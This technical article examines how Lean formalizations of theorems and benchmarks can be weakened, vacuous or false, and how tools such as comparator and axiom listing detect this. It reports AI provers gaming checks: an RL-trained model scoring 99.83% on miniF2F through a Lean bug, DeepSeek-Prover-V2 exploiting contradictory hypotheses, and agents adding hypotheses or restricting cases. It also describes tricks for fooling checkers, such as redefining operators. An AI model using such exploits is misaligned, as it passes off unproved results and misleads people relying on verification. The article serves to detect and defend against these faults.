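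Added hypotheses were one of three recurring faults. The Lean version of the book's Theorem 514A requires a bound on the size of a matrix that the book does not. The Lean version of Theorem 520B adds assumptions that something is invertible and that certain equations hold. The most common fault was incompleteness, where the Lean covers only part of a multi-part statement. The third fault was restricting a theorem to particular cases. Theorem 550A is about matrices of any size n, but the agents proved seven separate theorems, for n from 1 to 7. Meek and colleagues do not give a separate rate for added hypotheses, so the 42% is at best an upper limit on it.

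Two of them checked 20 verdicts by hand. They agreed with all ten approvals and eight of the ten rejections. In both disagreements, the judge had rejected a statement that follows normal Mathlib style. For example, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant C bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes C as an input, and a user can then state that such a C exists. The judge wrongly counted the input as an added hypothesis. If a fifth of all rejections were mistaken like this, the 42% would fall to about a third, but ten cases are too few to make that correction with any confidence.

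Comparing the projects requires more caution. Meek and colleagues suggest that their agents did worse because Mathlib covers so little of the subject, which is plausible, but the projects also differed in their models, methods and source texts. The M2F figure mostly checks M2F against itself, because the English for all but 30 of its statements came from M2F's own comments, not the original books. The audit is also not wholly independent of the field reports, since Ilin is one of its authors.

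### Proofs that the kernel never checked

Some well-known cases of models "cheating" in Lean resulted from a bug in Lean, not from added hypotheses. Zhu (May 2025, *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*) traced three wrong solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in Lean's front end, which reads a file and prepares it for the kernel. Rute (2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*) identifies them as one miniF2F proof and two solutions to problems from the Putnam university competition.

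The faulty proofs used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a helpful theorem and leaves a `sorry` in the proof. They combined it with a step that should have triggered a separate error. In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek was using, the combination suppressed both the error and the warning about `sorry`. Lean then dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. The file seemed to compile cleanly, but the theorem did not exist, so no later proof could have used it. The Lean developer Kim Morrison therefore classed the fault as a user-interface bug and not a soundness bug.

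In these cases the statement matched the benchmark's exactly, but nothing had checked the proof. Asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. The developers have since fixed the bug, but a proof that relies on an added hypothesis can pass Lean's check without any bug. Yang and colleagues later found no failures among DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs, though it is unclear whether the set they examined still included the faulty one.

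The episode does show how training can find a loophole that nobody intended. One participant in Rute's thread predicted that any model trained by reinforcement learning would use an exploit once it found one, since the reward treats the output as a correct proof. A few months later, Gittis (2025) reported a matching case in *Potential tactic bug*. A model's score on miniF2F had jumped to 99.83% during training, and all of its proofs relied on the same bug, though no one had asked it to cheat. This is a single anecdote from a forum.

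Models can also help find such faults before anyone exploits them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. An attacker would have needed to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and the bug did not affect comparator.

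## Vacuous and mis-stated theorems already present in benchmarks

A prover that can't edit a statement can still benefit from a bad hypothesis if the benchmark contains one. People and language models make mistakes when they translate problems into Lean, and some of these mistakes produce hypotheses that contradict each other. A prover can use the contradiction by accident. Automated provers try many steps, often including one that simplifies the hypotheses, and if the hypotheses simplify to `False`, the proof is finished.

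The Lean version of problem mathd_algebra_275 in miniF2F had a false hypothesis. The original problem supposes that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5. The Lean version wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power `1 / 4`, but Lean treated 1 and 4 as natural numbers and rounded the quotient down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis became 1 = 1/5. In the forum thread Rute (2025), *ProverBench*, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "solved" the problem with `exfalso`, while Kimina-Prover had not found such a proof. Neither team had noticed the error. Zhu suspected that reinforcement learning had taught DeepSeek's model to exploit such errors, though one example can't establish that.

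### How a minimal period became a contradiction

CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, once contained a subtler case, which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, work through in full. Problem C6 from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an infinite repeating word W made of the letters a and b. The word has minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ, and the task is to show that at least n shorter words have a certain property. The Lean version had these three hypotheses:

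```
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

In the second line, W has period N, so shifting the word by N letters leaves it unchanged. The third line is meant to make N the smallest period by ruling out every smaller one. But N' can be 0, and shifting a word by 0 letters never changes it, which gives a contradiction in three steps.

1. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so 0 is less than N.
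2. By the third hypothesis, W therefore does not have period 0.
3. W does have period 0, because the letter at position z + 0 is the letter at position z.

The conclusion then follows by explosion, which the goal-independence test described later can detect. Also requiring 0 < N' fixes the statement. The maintainers have since corrected the problem. The original error is easy to miss because a mathematician speaking aloud would say "no smaller number is a period".

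Ammanamanchi and colleagues give another example, in which the error comes from an indexing convention. The problem is an inequality about numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, with aₙ₊₁ defined as a₁ so that the last term wraps around to the first. The Lean version included aₙ₊₁ in the increasing list and also required it to equal a₁. No list of two or more numbers can satisfy both conditions.

### Lean's arithmetic conventions

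Besides the logarithm of 0, Mathlib assigns values to other expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Any number divided by 0 is 0, and the square root of a negative real number is 0. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 and division rounds down. These conventions make the library easier to use, but a formal statement can look the same as the ordinary one and mean something different.

FormalMath, the largest benchmark in the audit, has a problem about two sets of natural numbers. M contains the values of a² + 1 and N contains the values of b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so each of those gives 5. N then no longer contains 1 or 2, so it is a proper subset of M. The Lean theorem still states that M is a proper subset of N, which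 is false, so nobody can prove it.

An exercise in Dummit and Foote's textbook *Abstract Algebra* became false in a similar way. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, are translating the book's exercises into Lean. One exercise asks for a proof that (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ, where p is an odd prime and n is a positive integer. The prover Aristotle found a counterexample with n = 1 and p = 3. Lean evaluates 1 − 2 as 0, so the exponent is 3⁰ = 1, and 4 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The textbook mistakenly omits the condition that n is at least 2, which is needed to make the exponent a whole number.

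An altered expression tends to make the theorem false when it is in the conclusion, as in these two examples, and can make the theorem vacuous when it is in a hypothesis, as in mathd_algebra_275. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers described a convention for avoiding both problems. If a function with a restricted domain appears in a hypothesis, the formalizer adds a hypothesis that the input lies in that domain, and if it appears in the conclusion, the prover has to show this. The formalizer can omit the extra condition when it is obvious.

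Lean can also add variables to a theorem automatically. One ProverBench theorem mentions a number z in its conclusion, although z was introduced only inside an earlier hypothesis. By default, Lean treated the z in the conclusion as a new variable and required the theorem to hold for every z, which made it false. Zhu recommends turning off the setting that controls this, `autoImplicit`, for machine-translated statements so that Lean reports an error instead, as do Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

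### An automated audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such defects in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several of these benchmarks have competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 items in total, many of them copies of the same problems.

Most of the checkers look for risky operations. For a subtraction a − b on natural numbers, a checker uses Lean's automatic routines to try to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b ≤ a. For a division a / b, it tries to prove that b is not zero. It reports a finding only if the proof attempt fails. This works better than searching for the text "b ≠ 0", because a hypothesis such as 0 < b also makes the division safe. The routines still miss about 40% of the valid safeguards, for instance when a condition is inside a structure.

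Three other checkers look for more serious defects:

- The *counterexample* checker tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and looks for a case where the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails.
- The *vacuity* checker tries to prove that the hypotheses can't all hold.
- The *axiom* checker flags any axiom that the benchmark declares, as well as any `sorry` in a proof.

The audit produced 4,833 findings. The researchers count 398 of these as having a machine-checkable certificate that the theorem is unprovable or vacuous. The table gives one variant of each benchmark.

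| Benchmark | Items | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (full) | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (Kaiyu Yang's current version) | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| ProofNet (original statements) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The 4,833 findings are mostly warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 arithmetic warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. Such a problem does not necessarily make the theorem false or vacuous. In Rute's thread, Deming Xu described a miniF2F equation where a possible division by zero made the proof longer but did not seem to affect the answer.

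The certified total also needs some care, because ProverBench alone has 199 axiom findings, equal to half of the 398. Some of its axioms are certainly contradictory. One problem concerns an additive function T from pairs of integers to integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The Lean version begins:

```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

As with the axiom version of "n is less than 40", Lean treats this as a claim about every T, including the function that sends every pair to 0. For that function, the claim gives 0 = 3. Eric Wieser posted a one-line derivation of `False` in the thread.

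Other axioms in ProverBench are less harmful. Zhu noticed that when a problem has parts (a) and (b), the dataset sometimes states the answer to (a) as an axiom for use in (b). Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate the axiom checker with an axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is true, since multiplying both sides by the positive number 1 + a gives −a > −1 − a. Banning axioms from benchmark files is still sensible, but not all of the 199 axiom findings are contradictions. Outside ProverBench, the audit certified 190 findings in almost 10,000 items.

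### Errors that the automatic checks miss

A low certified count is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, the automatic checkers certified five findings. *Ground False*, another 2026 audit, examined 367 ProofNet statements and judged 104 (28%) to be false. A further 100 were not false but did not match the English. The two audits may have used slightly different versions of ProofNet, but that would hardly explain a gap between five and 104. Testing small integers can't refute most claims about topological spaces or infinite groups.

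*Ground False* combined Lean provability checks with a language-model judge and human review, and used the results to produce a corrected benchmark, ProofNet-Verified. It applied the same method to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements in each were unfaithful. It attributes most of this variation to how carefully people had curated the data.

Corrected versions may contain errors too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that the English and Lean versions disagree for more than half of miniF2F's problems, and released a repaired version with what it calls fully verified statements and proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers certified eight findings in each of the two editions of that version, including three counterexamples. These results are hard to reconcile, since a theorem with a valid proof has no counterexample.

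Human auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T on a vector space V because the Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The exercise is to prove that there is a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and whose image under T is the whole range of T. Any complement of the null space works as U, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that a complement exists even in infinite dimensions. The Lean statement is therefore true, and more general than the exercise.

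Experienced formalizers make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 research theorems that people formalized and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then checked them and found mistakes in the Lean code for 11 of the 50. For another seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The same source reports that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements, had 3,604 statements by October 2, 2026, and that its maintainers had merged 511 corrections for misformalization.

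Older models were less reliable at auditing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It did particularly badly on the category that includes contradictory premises.

### Empty statements in machine translations

Lee and colleagues compared how well six AI systems translated all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote. The systems had to write only the statements, with `sorry` allowed in place of proofs. Lee and colleagues also listed suspicious patterns that a simple text search can mostly detect. The counts below combine the five systems that had a single attempt at each exercise, and one statement can match several patterns.

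| Pattern in the Lean file | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| An existence claim that places no condition on the object, such as `∃ x, True` | 155 |
| The conclusion is `True` | 105 |
| The conclusion is `True` and the file also proves it | 42 |
| A helper definition is left as `sorry` | 20 |
| The central concept is defined as `True` | 14 |
| The hypothesis `True` stands in for a real condition | 10 |
| Placeholder text such as `some_condition` remains | 6 |
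| `sorry` appears inside the statement | 5 |
| A free parameter stands in for the answer | 1 |
| The conclusion is "P or not P" | 1 |

Between 0.6% and 4.6% of each system's statements matched at least one pattern. Lee and colleagues call many of these statements vacuous, but the fault is usually a trivial conclusion rather than hypotheses that can never hold. None of the patterns would catch the contradiction in the CombiBench problem.

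They also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge every file. It rated 45% of GPT-5's files and 51% of those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as faithful. Across all six systems, it reported a missing hypothesis 1,639 times and an extra one 286 times. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, so the exact numbers mean little, but it makes sense that missing hypotheses outnumber extra ones. A system that doesn't have to prove its statement gains nothing by adding assumptions, whereas the agents in Ilin's and in Chen and Huang's projects had to finish the proofs.

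Exercises that ask for an answer can also be passed without working it out. One exercise, for example, asks for the order of each element of the integers modulo 12. If the Lean file leaves blanks for the answers, a solver can fill each blank with the expression "the order of this element" and prove the theorem in one step. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a script to check that each submitted answer has the required form.

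### Erdős Problem 124

A formal statement can match its source and still be easier than the problem the source's author had in mind. In *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025), Boris Alexeev describes running Aristotle overnight on several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced a Lean proof for Problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two 1997 collections.

The problem concerns lists of whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(dᵢ − 1) is at least 1. The list 3, 4, 7 qualifies because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question for each such list is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct powers of its members, which for this list means distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7.

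The proof is short if the powers include d⁰ = 1. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let x be any power after the initial 1s. For a base d, the powers smaller than x are 1, d, d² and so on up to dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts over all the bases gives at least x − 1, by the condition on the fractions. So x is at most S + 1, where S is the sum of all the powers before it. If those earlier powers can make every total from 0 to S, including x extends the range to S + x without a gap. Repeating this reaches every integer.

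In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question, in which the sums may use only powers from dᵏ upwards, for some k ≥ 1. The bases must then have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. The short proof fails at the start because the sums can no longer use 1.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, confirmed in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that Aristotle had correctly solved a version of the problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. But it was the easier version, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, and Alexeev also thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle only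 with the easier one.

Comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 wording would not have revealed the difference; someone had to know about the 1996 paper. The proof was still a useful warning, because it showed that a problem open for nearly 30 years was about as hard as a competition question. That is weaker evidence of a misstatement than it sounds, since Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve the problem.

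Aristotle exposed other faulty statements by disproving them. The formal version of Problem 480 mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this mistake. Problem 56 has a genuine counterexample with a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize it, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with numbers as small as 2, because the conjecture lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted.

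### Effects on benchmark scores

A false statement lowers a prover's score because the prover fails on a problem that can't be solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with provably defective statements from four datasets and corrected them by hand. Neither DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nor Kimina-Prover-8B solved any of the originals. After the corrections, they solved three and two, respectively. If *Ground False* is right that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements are false, even a perfect prover could score at most about 72%.

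Most failures may still be due to the prover rather than the statement. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts attempted a sample of machine-generated statements that models had failed to prove, and they proved 78% of them. The main defect in the rest was missing hypotheses, such as a condition that a set is not empty.

Weak and vacuous statements raise benchmark scores. ProofNet#, a corrected edition of ProofNet, repairs many statements that were easier than the original exercises. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the provers they tested scored lower on the repaired versions. Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some ProverBench problems by using the contradictory axioms in them, although nobody in the thread counted these cases.

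Errors that raise a score and errors that lower it can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* measured the combined effect by having systems read a problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove the result. Published accuracies of up to 97% for translation and 69% for proof would give about 67% together if the errors were independent. The best combination achieved about 36%, and the audit attributed a considerable part of the shortfall to disagreements between miniF2F's English and Lean statements.

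## Fixing the statement and listing the axioms

A program can carry out the first two steps of an acceptance check. Before the proof arrives, a trusted person writes the theorem's statement and every definition it uses. The program then confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, which catches added hypotheses and altered definitions. Next, it lists the axioms the proof depends on and compares them with a permitted set, which catches unfinished proofs and assumptions declared as axioms.

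### Writing the statement in advance

For the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the trusted file is very short:

```
import Mathlib

theorem requested (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := sorry
```

Lean's developers call this file the challenge, and the `sorry` marks where the proof should go. The prover returns a second file, the solution, which contains a theorem with the same name and statement, its proof, and any lemmas the proof needs.

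The two statements can look the same and still mean different things. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line file that redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file builds without errors, its axiom list contains nothing suspicious, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a similar trick with `IsGreatest`, Mathlib's term for the greatest element of a set, meaning an element that belongs to the set and that nothing in the set exceeds. Redefining `IsGreatest` to mean only "belongs to the set" makes the theorem much easier to prove without changing its text.

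Lwin's checker compares the text of the two statements, ignoring spaces and comments, and separately rejects any new definition that changes what a name in the statement refers to. A more direct method is to compare the statements after Lean has resolved every name and symbol. The plus sign in the trusted statement then refers to addition and the one in Rute's refers to multiplication, so the comparison finds the mismatch. Rute proposed an official Lean tool of this kind. Comparator, which Lean's developers released later in 2025, makes this comparison.

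### How comparator works

The user writes a configuration file that names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, describes the procedure, which amounts to six steps:

1. *Build the challenge.* Comparator compiles the trusted file in a sandbox, where the process can read the computer's files but can write to almost nothing except the project's build folder.
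2. *Export the challenge.* A separate program converts the compiled file into a simple list of definitions, statements and proofs.
3. *Build and export the solution.* Comparator repeats the first two steps for the submitted file.
4. *Compare the statements.* Starting from each theorem's statement, comparator follows every definition it uses, every definition those use, and so on. The two exports must agree on all of them.
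5. *Check the axioms.* Comparator rejects the solution if a listed theorem depends on an axiom outside the permitted set.
6. *Replay the proofs.* The kernel checks the exported solution again from the beginning.

The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. A malicious file could alter the challenge or Lean itself. For the same reason, the user must not compile the solution before running comparator. The export protects comparator from malformed compiled files, which could compromise any program that loads them directly. The replay catches theorems that a file inserted into Lean's records without sending them to the kernel.

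Step 4 requires an exact match, so comparator rejects even a theorem stronger than the one requested. A prover with a stronger theorem can usually fix this by adding a line that derives the requested statement from it. A prover with only Variant C can't do the same, because Variant C assumes that n is less than 40 and nothing in the requested statement proves that.

Some challenges leave a definition for the prover to fill in, which allows the same trick as the blanks in the textbook exercises. If a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, the prover can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself. Comparator accepts this, so according to Reservoir's page, someone or something else must always check the definitions the prover supplies.

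Axiom Math's *verify_proof* runs a similar comparison more quickly, but it assumes that the kernel has checked every theorem in the compiled file. *AXLE* (2026), the paper describing the system, says that this assumption rarely causes problems for typical AI-generated proofs. For untrusted code, the tool's documentation still recommends slower alternatives, which are safer when nobody knows what a prover has learned to exploit.

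Verify_proof can also test whether a submission proves the negation of the requested statement, so a prover can respond honestly to a false request. For example, a prover asked to show that n² + n + 41 is always prime can return the counterexample n = 40 instead of adding a hypothesis.

### Independent kernels and remaining trust

Any checker can contain bugs, so acceptance by several separately written kernels is better evidence than acceptance by one. Comparator's `--paranoid` option makes it use several kernels. Lean's reference manual recommends this option for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

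The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, tests these kernels on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. The verified kernel con-leche rejected 94 and declined to process the other three. An experimental kernel written in Fortran accepted six. These scores are a reason to avoid the weaker kernels, but a kernel with a perfect score could still have a bug that no test covers.

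Kernels also differ in how independent they are. *Lean4Lean* (2024) and Lean's manual both describe the lean4lean checker as independent, but the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* says the code derives directly from the official kernel and so probably shares some of that kernel's bugs. If that is right, a referee should give more weight to agreement between the official kernel and nanoda than to agreement between the official kernel and lean4lean.

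The manual lists several assumptions that remain even after comparator accepts a proof. Lean's logic must be consistent, comparator and its sandbox must work properly, and the kernels must not all share a relevant bug. The challenge must also state the intended theorem. This last assumption matters most to a referee worried about added hypotheses, because adding kernels does not test it.

### What the axiom list contains

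The Lean command `#print axioms requested` lists the axioms behind the theorem `requested`. Lean stores every definition, theorem and axiom as a named entry. Each entry has a statement or type, and definitions and theorems also have a body, which for a theorem is its proof. The command explores these entries as follows:

1. Start with the theorem's own entry, and collect every name that appears in its statement and proof.
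2. Look up each name. If it belongs to an axiom, put it on the list.
3. Collect the names that appear in each of these entries in turn, skipping any entry already visited.
4. Stop when no unvisited names remain.

Suppose an author declares the axiom `euler`, which says that m² + m + 41 is prime for every m, uses it to prove a lemma, and uses the lemma to prove `requested`. The command follows the dependencies from `requested` through the lemma to `euler`, so it lists `euler`. It would also list `euler` if the chain ran through fifty lemmas in different files. It does not list axioms that the file declares but the theorem never uses.

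A normal Mathlib proof depends on some or all of Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext` says that if two propositions imply each other, they are equal. In symbols, (a ↔ b) → a = b.
- `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and supplies an element, without saying which. Lean uses it, with the other two axioms, to derive the law that every proposition is either true or false.
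- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, which treat related objects as one. If r relates a to b, then a and b become equal in the quotient by r. In the integers modulo 12, for example, 1 and 13 become the same element.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, accepts these three axioms or any subset of them. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

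If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the theorem or something it depends on has an unfinished proof. The check marks in Lean's editor don't reveal this reliably because, according to the manual, they appear beside a theorem even when it relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is `sorry`. Listing the axioms is also practical on a large scale. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed them for every compiled proof from three provers on four benchmarks, and found no `sorryAx` in the successful proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or from a small version of Kimina-Prover.

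An axiom with `_native` in its name comes from native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the answer. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Lean used to list two general axioms for such proofs, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since a change announced in *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), it adds a separate axiom for each calculation, and a reader can click on the axiom's name to find the step that produced it.

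This entry can be the only sign that something is wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports a false proof that relied on a mismatch between compiled code and its logical definition. Lean's editor showed the usual check marks, but the axiom list included `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A referee who allows native evaluation should read each such axiom's statement as well as its name. Axiom Math's documentation warns that an adversary could give a malicious axiom a name that fits the permitted pattern.

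An unexpected axiom can come from the existing project rather than from cheating by the prover. Lwin tested coding agents on 100 software-verification tasks from existing projects. Six combinations of model and tools solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but each had only 88 to 96 proofs that met a strict policy allowing the three standard axioms and no others. Lwin explains that lemmas already in a project can bring in `sorryAx` or native-evaluation axioms. A referee still needs to know about these axioms, since a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma hasn't been fully proved.

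Niels Voss pointed out in the thread that Rute started that Lean code can change how `#print axioms` behaves. A hostile file can therefore interfere with the command when someone runs it inside that file. Comparator avoids this problem by checking the axioms in the exported proof, outside the sandbox.

### When a declared axiom is legitimate

Mathematicians sometimes have good reasons to declare an axiom. Lean's manual mentions exploring the consequences of an idea before spending time proving it, and adopting a principle of reasoning that Lean's logic lacks. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, can also imagine using an axiom in place of an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, though he warns that each axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

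A referee can reasonably accept such an axiom if the person who requested the proof agreed to it in advance, someone competent has checked its exact wording, and the author reports the result as conditional on it. The prover shouldn't decide whether an axiom is acceptable.

Verify_proof supports this arrangement with an option that lets a solution use any axiom declared in the trusted statement, provided the solution repeats the axiom with the same name and type. The documentation's example declares an axiom that 1 = 2 and uses it to prove that 1 = 2. The tool checks that a solution uses only the agreed axioms, but it doesn't check whether those axioms are sensible.

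### Equivalents in other proof assistants

Other proof assistants have comparable checks, but they don't all report the same thing.

| System | Check | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Print Assumptions` | The axioms behind one theorem, including any statement whose proof ends in `Admitted` |
| Isabelle | `thm_oracles` | The oracles, or outside sources of unproved theorems, behind one theorem; `sorry` counts as one |
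| Agda | `--safe` option | An error if a file uses a postulate, Agda's word for an axiom, or certain other unsafe features |
| HOL Light | `axioms()` | Every axiom declared in the current session, whether or not a given theorem uses it |

Rocq's command is the closest to Lean's. In Isabelle, a referee also has to look for axioms that the author declared explicitly, because `thm_oracles` does not list them. HOL Light's list covers the whole session, so it can include an axiom that the theorem under review does not use.

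The need for this kind of audit was clear long before language models wrote proofs. In a 1998 essay on how to believe a machine-checked proof, Robert Pollack separated a proof's validity, which a small independent checker can establish, from the meaning of its statement, which needs a human reader. A related requirement, now called Pollack consistency, is that a statement printed by a system should keep its meaning when read back in. Rute's `1 + 0 = 0` fails this test because it means something else in an ordinary Lean file.

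Mark Adams later raised similar concerns about Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Adams proposed moving the proof from HOL Light to HOL Zero, where an independent auditor would examine the final theorem and the definitions and axioms it depends on, without having to read the proof. Comparator now automates much of the mechanical work for Lean, but someone still has to read the statement and definitions.

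### Why hypotheses don't appear on the list

The axiom list would not reveal the problem in any of the three bad versions of the theorem about n² + n + 41. A hypothesis is a local variable inside one theorem and has no entry of its own, so `#print axioms` never reports it as an assumption. The command does check the definitions that the hypothesis mentions, such as `Nat.Prime`, for axioms.

The table compares the variants with two submissions that leave the requested statement unchanged.

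| Submission | Axioms outside the standard three | Comparison with the trusted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A, assuming n > 2 and n² < 2n | None | Rejected |
| Variant B, assuming that m² + m + 41 is prime for every m | None | Rejected |
| Variant C, assuming n < 40 | None | Rejected |
| Requested statement, proved from the axiom `euler` | `euler` | Matches |
| Requested statement, with `sorry` as the proof | `sorryAx` | Matches |

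By the deduction theorem, Variant B and the proof from `euler` make the same assumption. Each passes the check that the other fails, so a referee needs both.

*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) reports that its main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. It also discloses that some of the theorems contain "bridge hypotheses", which are visible assumptions rather than axioms, so a reader who saw only the result of the axiom audit would not know about them.

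*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example. MIP* = RE is a theorem about how much a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. Language-model agents wrote a 126,367-line Lean proof of one of its main components. In April 2026, an automated issue tracker flagged a theorem that depended on `sorryAx` because the agents had left an earlier classical result unproved. The team withdrew that change, then made the unproved result an explicit hypothesis and added an automatic axiom audit. The assumption was now visible in the statement, but the new audit couldn't detect it. The finished theorem doesn't use the classical result, so the assumption doesn't affect it.

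As in Ilin's project, the count of unfinished proofs was misleading. On April 29, the project had only one explicit `sorry`, in its main theorem, but 114 of its 283 target declarations were still not fully formalized. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose to ten. This made the project look further from completion, but the new count reflected the remaining work more accurately.

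### What if the trusted statement is wrong?

Statement matching rejects Variants A, B and C only because the challenge contains the right theorem. If the challenge had contained Variant A's statement instead, comparator would have accepted the vacuous proof. It would also have accepted a proof of the old CombiBench problem about repeating words, because the contradictory hypotheses were in the benchmark's own statement.

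A trusted statement can also be too strong to prove, even when it is copied faithfully from a published paper. The theorem that Lu and colleagues formalized involves a whole number k and polynomials in m variables, with degree at most d in each variable. In the paper, k must be at least md, which allows k = 0 when d = 0. The theorem's error bound has a factor of k², so at k = 0 the theorem implies that the provers' answers agree perfectly with some polynomial, which must be constant because d = 0. But when the permitted failure probability is 1, provers who answer 0 at one point and 1 at another can satisfy the theorem's conditions without matching any constant.

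Lu and colleagues therefore added the hypothesis that k is greater than 0. They also required k to be at least 400md, because a later step in the published proof needs it. A referee who allowed no changes to the printed statement would have rejected the repaired theorem as a mismatch, even though the printed version can have no sound proof.

The trusted party therefore needs a way to amend the statement. In this project, agents could report a suspected error in the paper, but human supervisors decided whether to correct the paper or repair the Lean code. The team recorded 25 such discrepancies. Changing a challenge is acceptable under such a procedure because someone other than the prover decides whether the new hypothesis belongs in the statement.

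The team also used comparator in an unusual order, creating the challenge file after finishing the proof. They exported the main theorem and all the definitions it needs into one file that imports only Mathlib, and comparator confirmed that the library proves this statement. This showed that the theorem in the short file was the one that the long library proved, but because the file came from the library, the match could not show that the statement was right. The evidence for that came from people, including an author of the original paper, who checked the theorem and traced its definitions down to Lean's basic concepts.

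When nobody has written a trusted statement, the referee has to review each hypothesis individually, as the next section describes.

### Keeping the list as a test, and who can edit it

An axiom list is correct only for the version of the project that produced it. A later edit to a lemma can introduce `sorryAx` into theorems that passed the previous day. Some projects therefore store the expected list as a regression test, which runs again whenever the code changes. In Lean, such a test can look like this:

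```
/-- info: 'main' depends on axioms:
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound] -/
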